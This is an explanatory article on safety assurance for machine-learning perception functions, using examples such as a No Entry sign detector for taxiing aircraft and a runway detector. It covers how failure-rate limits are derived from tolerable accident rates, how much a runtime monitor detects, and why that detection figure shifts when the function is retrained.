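# Measuring the performance limits of machine-learning functions and the detection capability of their monitors for safety assurance

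## What has to be measured, and why two numbers are needed

A learned function is a component built by fitting a mathematical model, usually a neural network, to example data. Driver-assistance systems use learned functions to find pedestrians in camera images, and aircraft makers are developing ones that find the runway during landing. These functions sometimes make mistakes, so engineers often add a monitor, a separate component that checks the function's inputs, internal states or outputs, and rejects them or triggers a safe reaction when something looks wrong. Arguing that the pair is safe enough requires two quantities. One is the function's performance limit, meaning how often it fails and under which conditions its failure rate becomes unacceptable. The other is the monitor's detection capability, meaning the share of the function's dangerous failures that the monitor catches.

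### Errors that repeat exactly

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a small example from aviation. A camera films the ground ahead of a taxiing aircraft, and a neural network classifies each image by whether it shows a No Entry sign. When enough images in a batch of twelve are classified as showing one, the system warns the crew that they are nearing a restricted area.

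Training ends before the aircraft goes into service, and from then on the network is a fixed mathematical function. If it fails to detect the sign in an image, it will fail every time it receives that image. Safety engineers call such errors systematic, in contrast to the random failures of a relay or a memory chip, which can work today and break tomorrow under the same conditions.

It may seem odd to give something so regular a failure probability. The chance lies in the inputs. Nobody can say which images the camera will deliver next month, and, as Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out for software in general, nobody fully knows in advance which inputs trigger a failure either. Let Pr(x) be the relative frequency of image x in use, and let 1_f(x) equal 1 if the network f gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Pai then defines

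P(failure) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · Pr(x),

the long-run share of inputs on which the function errs. The frequencies Pr(x) make up the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use.

The failure probability therefore depends on both the function and how it is used. Suppose a sign detector misses 30 percent of signs in low sun and 1 percent otherwise. At an airport where 2 percent of the images have low sun, it misses 1.6 percent of signs overall; where 20 percent do, the same network misses 6.8 percent. Zhao makes the same point about two users of one program, and supports it with an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each surfaced on average about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces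 every five years lowers it by 0.2. The situations a detector cannot handle therefore have to be weighted by how often they occur, not just counted.

Engineers cannot compute the sum over all possible images, so they test a sample and report a confidence bound, a limit that the true failure rate stays within at a stated level of confidence, given the test results.

Some safety engineers distrust failure probabilities for software. Pai notes that aviation guidance for conventional software deliberately avoids them and demands a more rigorous development process where the consequences of failure are worse. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that measuring software through random failures is infeasible and also unhelpful, because a systematic failure has a cause in the design and a rate does not help anyone find it. Khlaaf is right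 that a rate does not help find the cause, since nobody could tell from "6.8 percent" that the problem is low sun. The objection that measurement is infeasible is weaker against the probability defined above, which treats the arrival of inputs as random and the network as fixed. But that probability holds only for inputs that arrive as assumed, so someone has to state the assumption. Part of that statement is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to work, and Khlaaf also wants risk assessments of AI systems to start from it.

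### Four outcomes

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as a component that checks whether the system is violating a safety property and, if so, triggers a corrective action. The paper stresses that a monitor should be simple, so that engineers can make it highly reliable. It also explains that learned perception needs a monitor because the network has no full specification to verify it against, its reasoning is hard to trace, the space of possible images is too large to test, and its confidence scores can be high when it is wrong.

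On any given input the function is right or wrong, and the monitor is silent or raises an alarm. That makes four outcomes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, counted them for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from the training data, with three monitors in series. Scaled to 1,000 images, their results look like this:

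| | Monitor silent | Monitor alarmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Function right** | 487 (output used, correctly) | 311 (false alarm) | 798 |
| **Function wrong** | 105 (failure missed) | 97 (failure caught) | 202 |
| **Total** | 592 | 408 | 1,000 |

The function fails on 202 of 1,000 images, a failure rate of 20.2 percent. Detection capability is the share of those failures that the monitor catches, which is 97 of 202, or 48 percent (bottom row). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the monitor wrongly rejects, which is 311 of 798, or 39 percent (top row). The residual hazard rate is how often the function fails and the monitor misses the failure, here 105 in 1,000 images, or 10.5 percent. Depending on the system, engineers state this rate per input, per demand, per hour or per kilometre.

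Denominators cause much confusion in this field. Dario and colleagues use their own measures, safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, and divide all three by the total number of images. Their safety gain is 9.7 percent, and reading that as the share of failures caught would be wrong by a factor of five.

The bottom row also depends on what counts as a failure. In this experiment, an image counted as wrong if the network drew a box where there was no runway or failed to match the true box. A match required an overlap of at least 0.7, calculated as the two boxes' shared area divided by their combined area. Many applications use 0.5. A lower threshold would have moved some images from the bottom row to the top without any change to the network or the monitors. Only dangerous failures matter for a safety argument, so the safety analysis has to define which failures are dangerous.

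### Why one number will not do

The residual hazard rate is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the monitor misses: 0.202 × 0.52 ≈ 0.105. This is the figure that bears on harm, but measuring it alone would hide differences between systems. A function that fails on 1 percent of inputs and has no monitor has a residual hazard rate of 1 percent, and so does one that fails on 10 percent of inputs with a monitor that catches nine failures in ten. If the second system's monitor stops working, its hazard rate rises tenfold.

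Engineers also cannot measure the monitors once and reuse the figure after the detector changes. Suppose the developers of the runway detector retrained it and this fixed exactly the 97 failures that the monitors used to catch. The failure rate would fall by almost half. The residual hazard rate would stay at 10.5 percent, and detection capability would drop from 48 percent to zero, even though the monitors were unchanged. This case is extreme, but milder versions are plausible because the inputs that better training fixes first may well be the ones that already looked suspicious. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) warns against assuming that components fail independently and recommends basing estimates of correlated failure on experimental data where possible.

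The numbers also depend on conditions. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial noise to the same runway images, the network's failure rate rose from 20 to 82 percent, so a single average over clean and noisy images would not describe the failure rate on either.

Detection capability also means little without the false-alarm rate. A monitor that rejected every image would catch all 202 failures but leave the pilot with no runway detector. In the experiment, the three monitors together rejected almost four in ten correct outputs, and Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for safety-critical use.

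A monitor may recognise a failure too late to prevent the harm. Coverage is a useful term for the stricter measure, which counts a failure as caught only if the reaction averts the harm. Pai's sign detector shows how tight the margin can be. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, so it travels about 66 metres between the alert and stopping. The system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. If stopping the aircraft depended on the pilot, a monitor that discovered an overlooked sign two seconds into the approach would raise the detection count, but the aircraft would not stop in time.

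### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the threat they address, and their runway experiment contains one of each.

An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers intended. The runway detector's monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with a cone of permitted approaches, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side. Such rules are easy to read and verify, but they can only check conditions that the available sensors measure. The ODD also required clear daylight and no fog, which the monitor could not check because the data included no weather information.

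An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is designed to detect inputs unlike the function's training data. The monitor in the experiment computed four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and raised an alarm if any of them fell among the extreme values of the training set. It did not use the network's response to the image. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some OOD inputs are harmless, and that some inputs resembling the training data still lead to errors. With the heaviest artificial fog, this monitor rejected about 95 percent of the images, while the network was wrong on 29 percent.

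The remaining kind of monitor looks for signs that the model itself is making a mistake. Dario and colleagues call it an out-of-model-scope monitor, where the model scope is the set of inputs that the model gets right. Their monitor recorded the values in the network's last layer for correct detections during training and enclosed those values in boxes. It raised an alarm when the values for a new detection fell outside the boxes. Other monitors of this kind use low confidence scores, disagreement between several networks, or implausible outputs such as an object that vanishes from one frame to the next.

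Researchers have not settled on names for the types of monitor. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguished environment monitors, which check the inputs for conditions known to cause trouble, from health monitors, which check the internal state, and behaviour monitors, which compare inputs and outputs with fixed bounds. In machine-learning research, "OOD detector" often covers methods that read the network's internal values, and Dario and colleagues would move most of those to their out-of-model-scope class. The label matters because it tends to determine how a monitor is tested. Researchers who score a detector only on how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar images have not measured its detection capability, because that requires recording whether the function was wrong on each image.

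### The argument the numbers serve

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, arguments and evidence. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so engineers break it down until each narrower claim can be checked against evidence. For a monitored sign detector, the narrower claims might be that the network misses a sign in no more than a given share of images, that the test images resemble those the aircraft will meet, and that the monitor catches a given share of the misses in time.

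Each "given share" is an acceptance target, a number that a measured quantity must meet for the system to be accepted. The target is fixed before anyone judges the evidence, because a target chosen after the test could always be set so that the system passes. For example, Pai's network may miss at most 10 percent of the images that contain a sign. Pai derives this figure from a limit on how often the whole warning system may fail per flight hour.

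### Diagnostic coverage, the hardware ancestor

Rating a monitor by a percentage is older than machine learning. Electronic safety systems test themselves while they run, and functional safety engineers rate those tests by diagnostic coverage. The general standard, IEC 61508, as quoted by Schneider Electric, defines this as the "fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures" that results from automatic diagnostic tests. If a part fails dangerously at rate λ and the tests have coverage DC, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is λ · (1 − DC). A part with 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and 99 percent coverage therefore has one undetected dangerous failure per billion hours. The residual hazard rate is calculated the same way. According to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, uses the term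 similarly, for the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control.

The final draft of the standard's hardware part (IEC, 1999) set three bands of coverage: 60 percent for low, 90 for medium and 99 for high. The bands are usable because the draft lists, for each type of component, the faults that tests must find to earn each band. For a safety system's sensors, low coverage requires finding signals stuck at one value, while medium and high coverage also require finding broken connections, short circuits, drift and oscillation. Other tables limit the coverage that can be claimed for each test technique. For working memory, a simple "checkerboard" test earns low coverage at most, a "walk-path" test medium and a "galpat" test high. The draft also requires that, where a continuously operating safety function depends on a single channel, the interval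 between tests plus the time to react be shorter than the time the fault needs to cause a hazardous event.

Engineers still work this way. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a reference value of 99 percent or more, obtained by comparing duplicated input signals.

Nobody has such a list for a learned function. Hardware engineers have published failure rates for each type of part and a short list of the ways parts break. The IEC draft acknowledges that no one can list every physical cause of failure in complex hardware, but a test can detect a stuck signal whatever caused it, and the same memory test finds the same faults in the next chip of that type. A network can fail on images scattered among more possibilities than anyone can enumerate, and two networks trained for the same task fail on different ones. Security evaluators have the same problem.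 They test against lists of requirements, entry by entry, but *SoK* (2026) observes that the characteristic failures of a machine-learning component are "discovered rather than specified".

The hardware methods still apply to the processor that runs the network, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) treats random hardware errors separately from systematic errors and from insufficient outputs of the AI. For the network's own errors, no table assigns 90 percent to a type of monitor. Engineers have to run the monitor with the function it will monitor, on inputs whose right answers they know, and count the errors it detects. The runway detector's result of 48 percent with three monitors running would not reach the lowest hardware band.

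## Safety analysis: from a tolerable accident rate to a requirement on the model

No table lists the performance that a learned function or its monitor must achieve, so engineers derive the targets from the surrounding system. They identify the harm that could result if the system misbehaves, decide how often that harm may occur, and divide this tolerable rate among the system's parts. They then convert the learned function's share into a requirement they can test, such as the maximum fraction of images in which a detector may miss a sign. Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft is a complete worked example, and it also shows where such a derivation can go wrong.

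### How much risk is tolerable

Engineers and regulators use several, sometimes conflicting, principles to decide how much risk a new system may bring. In French railway practice, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces (GAMAB). The German principle of minimum endogenous mortality starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year among older children, and allows a technical system to add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should bear, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two figures, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. For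 automated driving, many people favour a "positive risk balance", meaning less harm than human drivers cause.

Road traffic in Germany kills about 3 people in 100,000 each year. A fleet of automated cars that matched this record would satisfy GAMAB but cause three times the deaths allowed under minimum endogenous mortality. Under ALARP it would be tolerable only if making the cars safer cost far too much for the risk it removed. The choice of principle alone can therefore change the target by a large factor.

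Civil aviation uses a fixed scale that sets a maximum probability for each class of failure severity. Engineers first carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each aircraft function can fail and rate the severity of the worst credible effect. A "minor" failure condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, and Pai gives its limit as 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. For large aircraft, the limits for "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic" conditions are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per flight hour.

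### The network's share

A fault tree relates the limit for the aircraft to the failure rates of its parts. The unwanted event is at the top, with the failures that could cause it below. An OR gate joins failures that can each cause the event above them, and their probabilities roughly add if they are rare. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen together to cause it, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Engineers can combine known failure rates to check whether the top event stays within its limit, or divide the limit among the parts to set a maximum failure rate for each.

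Pai took the sign-warning system and its budgets from the case study in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The system can warn the crew or apply the brakes itself, but Pai analyses only the warning. Loss and malfunction of the warning both count as minor, because the crew already watch for No Entry signs and slow down when they see one. The system is extra protection in case the crew are distracted. If the aircraft relied on it to stop, the severity would need a new rating, and every number below could change.

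Pai also corrected the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A warning can be missing even when all the equipment works, because the network did not recognise the sign. In the revised tree, the warning malfunctions if the cockpit's flight warning system malfunctions, if that system's alerting logic contains an error, or if the braking controller malfunctions. The controller malfunctions if its decision logic is wrong or if it receives a wrong result from the sign detector. Random hardware failures have a separate branch.

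Pai follows recommended practice in assigning no probability to errors in the conventional software, but departs from convention by assigning a failure probability to the learned component. Pai justifies this departure with the definition of failure probability from the previous section.

Pai assumes an average flight of four hours, so the limit of 1 in 1,000 per hour allows 40 in 10,000 per flight. The network's share is a tenth of that, so its budget for missed signs is 4 in 10,000 per flight. The aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight, which halves the budget to 2 in 10,000 for each encounter with a sign. Pai states this figure "per taxi operation", but the halving makes sense only per encounter, and the rest of the derivation uses it that way.

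The share of one tenth is a design choice. Designers propose a split, check that the parts together stay within the limit, and give more of the budget to parts that cannot be improved. Pai acknowledges that different budgets would lead to different requirements but says the method would stay the same. For the tree, Pai also assumes that the camera works and is calibrated, that no data are corrupted in transit, that image processing adds nothing harmful, and that the airport contains no objects that resemble the sign. Another part of the safety analysis has to cover each of these assumptions, or the real hazard rate will be higher than the calculated one.

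The system has no separate monitor, so the derivation yields no target for detection capability. Adding a monitor would put an AND gate above the network, and the monitor's target would follow from how far the network exceeded its budget.

### Twelve images and a vote

The budget applies to encounters, but developers train and test the network on single images. The system combines the twelve images from an approach by a vote, confirming a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore overlooks a sign when the network misses it in seven or more.

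Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the twelve results are independent of each other and p is the same for all of them, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, and

P(sign overlooked) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ.

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are the missed ones. The term pⁱ is the probability of missing all of those, and (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ is the probability of getting all the others right. (Pai's printed version has a misprint in the last exponent, but the published results follow from the formula given here.)

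The probability of overlooking the sign reaches the target of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 0.5 in 10,000. The network must therefore have a false negative rate of at most 0.1 in testing, or a recall of at least 0.9. Missing one sign image in ten is ordinary performance by current standards, but the vote makes it appear sufficient to meet the target.

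The rule of six detections is a choice. The table shows what the formula gives for other rules. It also shows the false warnings that would result if the network detected a sign in 10 percent of images that contain none, which is an arbitrary figure.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | False confirmations per 10,000 sets of 12 sign-free images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.173 | 43 |
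| 6 | 0.124 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

With a more lenient rule, a weaker network is acceptable, but the system confirms more signs that are not there. Pai's requirements cover only missed signs. Pai leaves false detections to future work and concedes that omitting them makes the current requirements "more optimistic than they should be".

Pai reports that the earlier case study, by Dmitriev and colleagues, set a much looser requirement, allowing a miss rate of 0.19 per image with confirmation at five detections. That study used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare, and Pai finds the justification for this thin. Most of the gap between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the confirmation rule, since the binomial formula with five detections would allow 0.173. At a miss rate of 0.19, the same formula gives about 4 overlooked signs in 10,000 encounters, which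 is twice the target and happens to equal the budget before halving. The two careful analyses considered the same system, hazard and budget, yet their requirements differ by a factor of almost two once Pai's margin is included. Neither is obviously wrong about the hazard, but they use different methods to convert the target per encounter into a miss rate per image.

Pai adds a requirement on single encounters, a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187. This is the average number of misses in twelve images at p = 0.1 plus one standard deviation, all divided by twelve. An encounter may therefore have at most two misses. But under the same binomial model, a network that exactly met the main requirement would produce three or more misses in about 11 percent of encounters, nearly all of which would still end in a correct warning. The ratio could be used to flag encounters for review, but as a strict limit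 on every encounter it would rule out a network that is acceptable under the rest of the derivation.

If the hazard were major instead of minor, the limit would be a hundred times stricter and the target would fall to 2 in a million encounters. The tolerable miss rate per image would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.062, because with a vote over twelve independent images, halving the network's error rate makes a failure about a hundred times less likely. This holds only if the images really are independent.

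### How many test images

To limit the difference between the network's true miss rate and the rate measured in a test, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on how far the average of a sample can stray from the true average. If η is the number of independent test samples and ε is the largest difference one is willing to accept, then

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²).

Calling the right-hand side δ and solving for the number of samples gives η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

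Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between the required rate of 0.1 and the boundary of 0.124, and δ to 1 in 1,000. With these values, the test needs 26,393 samples. In a test of that size, the chance that the measured rate of missed signs differs from the network's true rate by more than 1.2 percentage points is at most 1 in 1,000.

Both choices are debatable. Using the whole distance to the boundary, without the safety factor of one half, would reduce the required number of samples to about 6,600, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of ε. Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the permitted failure rate per flight hour, but the two are largely unrelated, since δ is the risk that a test result is misleading and the failure rate is how often the warning fails in service. Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic, as Pai notes, because it holds for any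 input distribution. The Normal approximation to the binomial would require roughly 7,000 samples at the same ε and δ.

The requirement that the samples be independent is more troublesome. Twelve images from one approach show the same sign in the same light, so they do not count as twelve independent samples. A developer who collected 26,393 images from about 2,200 approaches would therefore have far fewer independent samples than the inequality requires. The images would also have to match the mix of airports, seasons and times of day in which the system will operate.

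### When the misses come together

The vote relies on the same assumption. At the highest taxiing speed, the aircraft records its twelve images in little more than a second. If the network misses a sign in one image because of glare, a dirty lens or the sign's unusual appearance, it is likely to miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network either finds the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then means 0.1 per encounter, and the system misses 1,000 signs in 10,000 instead of 2, which is 500 times the target.

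A detector can overlook too many signs even when its misses are far from perfectly correlated. The hypothetical detector from the previous section misses 30 percent of signs in low sun and 1 percent otherwise. Suppose that the light stays the same throughout an approach and, generously, that misses are independent given the light. In low sun, the detector then misses seven or more of twelve images, and so overlooks the sign, in about 3.9 percent of encounters. If a fifth of an airport's encounters take place in low sun, the detector misses 6.8 percent of images overall, which is within Pai's limit of 10 percent, but it overlooks 77 signs in 10,000, almost 40 times the target. If only 2 percent of encounters take place in low sun, it misses 1.6 percent of images and still overlooks nearly four times as many signs as the target allows.

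Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated series, so the independence condition "is not met". Pai argues that the requirements still satisfy the safety target, because Pai calculated them from it, and uses the binomial model only to specify them. To verify the requirements, engineers have to test the finished system against all of them on realistic sequences of correlated images, including the limit of 2 in 10,000 on overlooked signs.

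The second part is sound and important. A developer who measured a miss rate of 0.1, put it into the formula and reported 0.5 overlooked signs in 10,000 would be doing what Pai forbids. The first part holds only inside the model. Pai supports it by arguing that random behaviour lies between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong. But a requirement derived for the middle of that range does not protect against behaviour in the worse half. For example, the detector in low sun meets the requirement on single images but fails the target from which the requirement was derived.

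The limit on single images is not necessary either. Between the first and last of the twelve images, the aircraft closes from 85 metres to about 66, and the sign appears almost 30 percent larger. A network that always missed the sign in the first five images, when it was smallest, and always found it in the other seven would have a miss rate of 42 percent but never overlook a sign. The figure of 0.1 is therefore useful as a design goal that developers can aim at before a complete system exists, and a network with a much higher miss rate probably needs more work. But meeting that goal is very weak evidence of safety unless developers also measure how the misses cluster.

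The developer therefore has to test whole encounters. To support a limit of 2 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, they would need about 15,000 independent encounters without an overlooked sign. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights, which is a lot for a test programme, though an airline's fleet could record them in the background. Testing 26,393 images instead would not measure how often the model overlooks a sign over a whole encounter.

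### Road vehicles: acceptance criteria and validation targets

Carmakers need a longer chain of steps than Pai's, and their standards leave them to set the numbers. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. An example is a camera system that has no fault but classifies a white lorry as sky. Developers following the standard define an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the level of risk they regard as reasonable, and may be based on principles such as GAMAB, ALARP or positive risk balance. The validation target is a value that testing has to reach to support the claim that the criterion is met, such as a number of hours driven without a certain event.

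Getting from one to the other takes a chain of conditional probabilities:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(someone is exposed) × P(nobody averts the accident) × P(injury).

Suppose a developer accepts one injury per 100 million hours from unnecessary emergency braking. Assume that another car is following closely one time in ten, that its driver fails to react in one such case in ten, and that one in ten of the resulting collisions injures someone. The car may then brake unnecessarily at most once per 100,000 hours. To demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 300,000 hours without such an event. If the developer misjudged each of the three probabilities by a factor of two in the same direction, the permitted rate would be wrong by a factor of eight.

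The chain has so far reached only the behaviour of the car. Tracking objects from frame to frame, fusing camera and radar data, and deciding when to brake are all steps between the perception network and that behaviour. Two pedestrian detectors can have the same recall, each missing 2 percent of the pedestrians in a set of images, and still create different risks. One may miss people in scattered single frames, which the tracker can bridge, while the other consistently misses people in wheelchairs. Distance matters too, since a car can do nothing about a pedestrian it first detects five metres ahead, while a miss at 150 metres may have no consequence. Pai's example avoids most of these complications because its network detects one type of object, gives a yes-or-no output, and works within a window of fixed length.

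Pai surveyed the automotive literature and found this step missing throughout. In 2019 Burton and colleagues expressed the link between the network and the system as a contract, under which the network guarantees a stated performance if its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. In 2024 Burton, Herd and Zacchi evaluated such contracts with subjective logic, a calculus that keeps doubt about the evidence separate from the estimate itself. They proposed that this could help set targets that satisfy the safety objectives, but according to Pai they did not explain how. Pai makes a similar complaint about two studies by Gauerhof and colleagues, which give requirements for pedestrian detectors and reasons for them, but only limited guidance on how to derive the values from a tolerable level of risk.

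Under ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, developers are to refine the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the AI system and support them with an assurance argument. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor ISO 21448 prescribes a failure rate for the function or a detection capability for a monitor. A monitor may form part of the argument, but its developers have to work out how good it needs to be.

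### Aviation: a standard in draft and rules in preparation

Aviation has the severity scale, and its authorities are now writing rules for the part below it. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning, which will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the seventh draft.

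It deliberately covers only models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment and that do not change afterwards. It also applies only up to development assurance level C, the middle of five levels of rigour, which aviation assigns to functions whose failure would have major effects. This limit includes Pai's warning, whose failure conditions are minor, but excludes a landing system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, however low its measured error rate.

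The presentation contains no numerical target for either function or monitor. It describes objectives for the development process, whose strictness depends on the severity of a failure, and leaves the required performance to be set at the system level. Two of its statements look hard to reconcile unless a tolerable error rate is part of the requirement. The first is that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which suggests such a rate. The second is that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which seems to leave no room for one. If the requirement sets a limit of 10 percent, a network that misses 8 percent of signs is correct and one that misses 12 percent is incorrect. The source of the limit therefore matters a great deal, and Pai attempts to derive one. Pai notes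 that parts of that work have informed the committee.

SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from August to mid-September of that year. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the document as still under development and calls it the first international standard on the subject. A second issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

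The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards binding rules. Its main guidance for machine learning is a concept paper. The second issue, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that work alongside them under human oversight. According to EASA's roadmap for AI, certification projects already use the concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements the agency writes for a design its ordinary rules do not cover. The second issue proposes relating the safety objectives for an aircraft to the performance metrics of its models. As Pai points out, it does not say how to derive a requirement on the model from the safety objective, which metrics to choose, or which values are acceptable, so an applicant with a budget of 2 in 10,000 cannot get a number for the function from it.

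EASA (2026) told the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific in September that it currently expects evidence that a system performs its function within its declared operating conditions, including robustness tests and "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment". It also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance, shifts in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but it sets no minimum detection capability. The amount of assurance should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the output. For software tools used by approved organisations, full and independent checking of the output may remove the need to qualify the tool.

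This last idea is close to the reasoning behind a monitor, since a reliable check on the output reduces the evidence needed about the function itself. But the check has to be full and independent, which is a demanding condition. The runway monitors in the previous section missed about half of the failures. They did not check for every kind of error and could not replace evidence about the network.

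EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are detailed specifications on trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period had closed in March and that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses in September. The proposal sets out general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt these standards to the individual fields of aviation. Numerical targets for particular functions would fit more naturally there than in the general text, because severity and exposure differ between a cockpit warning and a maintenance tool.

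On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open to comments for ten weeks. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent during the operation. Pai could rate a missed sign as minor because two pilots were looking out of the window. An aircraft that taxis itself has no pilots watching for signs, so its sign detector would start from a stricter severity class, and the clustering of its errors would matter more.

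## Probability theory: what a function and its monitor achieve together

A safety analysis such as Pai's ends with a limit on how often the system may fail dangerously. If a monitor watches the learned function, two things must happen on the same input before anyone comes to harm: the function fails, and the monitor does not avert the consequences. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(failure and no rescue) = P(failure) × P(no rescue, given a failure).

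With f for the failure rate, c for coverage and h for the residual hazard rate, this becomes

h = f × (1 − c).

The formula does not assume that the function and the monitor fail independently, because c is defined only over inputs on which the function has failed. It is exact for one function, one monitor and one operational profile. It gives wrong results when engineers take f from one version of the function and c from another.

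### From one target to two

Suppose the system may fail dangerously on at most T of its inputs. Rearranging the formula gives the coverage it needs:

c ≥ 1 − T/f.

If a function fails once in 100 inputs and the system's target is 1 failure in 10,000, the monitor needs 99 percent coverage. If the function fails once in 1,000 inputs, 90 percent is enough. The previous section's hypothetical sign detector, which overlooked 77 signs in 10,000 encounters at a sunny airport, would need a monitor with 97.4 percent coverage to meet Pai's limit of 2.

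Developers can therefore choose between improving the function and improving the monitor, but the more a safety argument relies on the monitor, the more accurate the measurement of its coverage has to be. Losing one percentage point of coverage doubles the residual hazard rate when coverage is 99 percent, but raises it by only 2 percent when coverage is 50 percent.

### Why coverage changes with the function

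Suppose a function fails on 1 percent of inputs. Ninety percent of its errors are easy to detect, and the monitor catches these 99 percent of the time. The other 10 percent are hard to detect, and it catches these 30 percent of the time. Coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 92 percent. The developers then retrain the function, which removes 90 percent of the easy errors and none of the hard ones. The table lists errors per 10,000 inputs. Its last row shows a variant in which retraining also adds two hard errors.

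| Function | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors | Coverage | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 100 | 92% | 7.9 |
| Retrained | 9 | 10 | 19 | 63% | 7.1 |
| Retrained, two new hard errors | 9 | 12 | 21 | 60% | 8.5 |

Retraining cuts the errors by 81 percent but the residual hazard rate by only about 10 percent. Multiplying the new failure rate by the old miss rate of 7.9 percent gives 1.5 missed errors, but the actual number is almost five times as large. In the last row, the system is more dangerous than the original even though its function makes 79 percent fewer errors.

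A monitor's coverage depends on the controller it monitors, an effect that Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) observed in a driving simulation. A developer who updates a function often therefore cannot rely on measuring coverage once, by extensive simulation, and multiplying the monitor's miss rate by the failure rate of each new version. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, they call this solution "illusory", although estimating the two rates separately takes much less testing than estimating the accident rate directly.

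The theory predates the current interest in neural networks. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, modelled a program that does the work and a checker that examines its output. One of their examples is a program that calculates sines, with a checker that raises an alarm whenever the result exceeds 1. The checker catches every error if the program's wrong results are all above 1, and none if they are all too small, even though the program could have the same failure rate in both cases.

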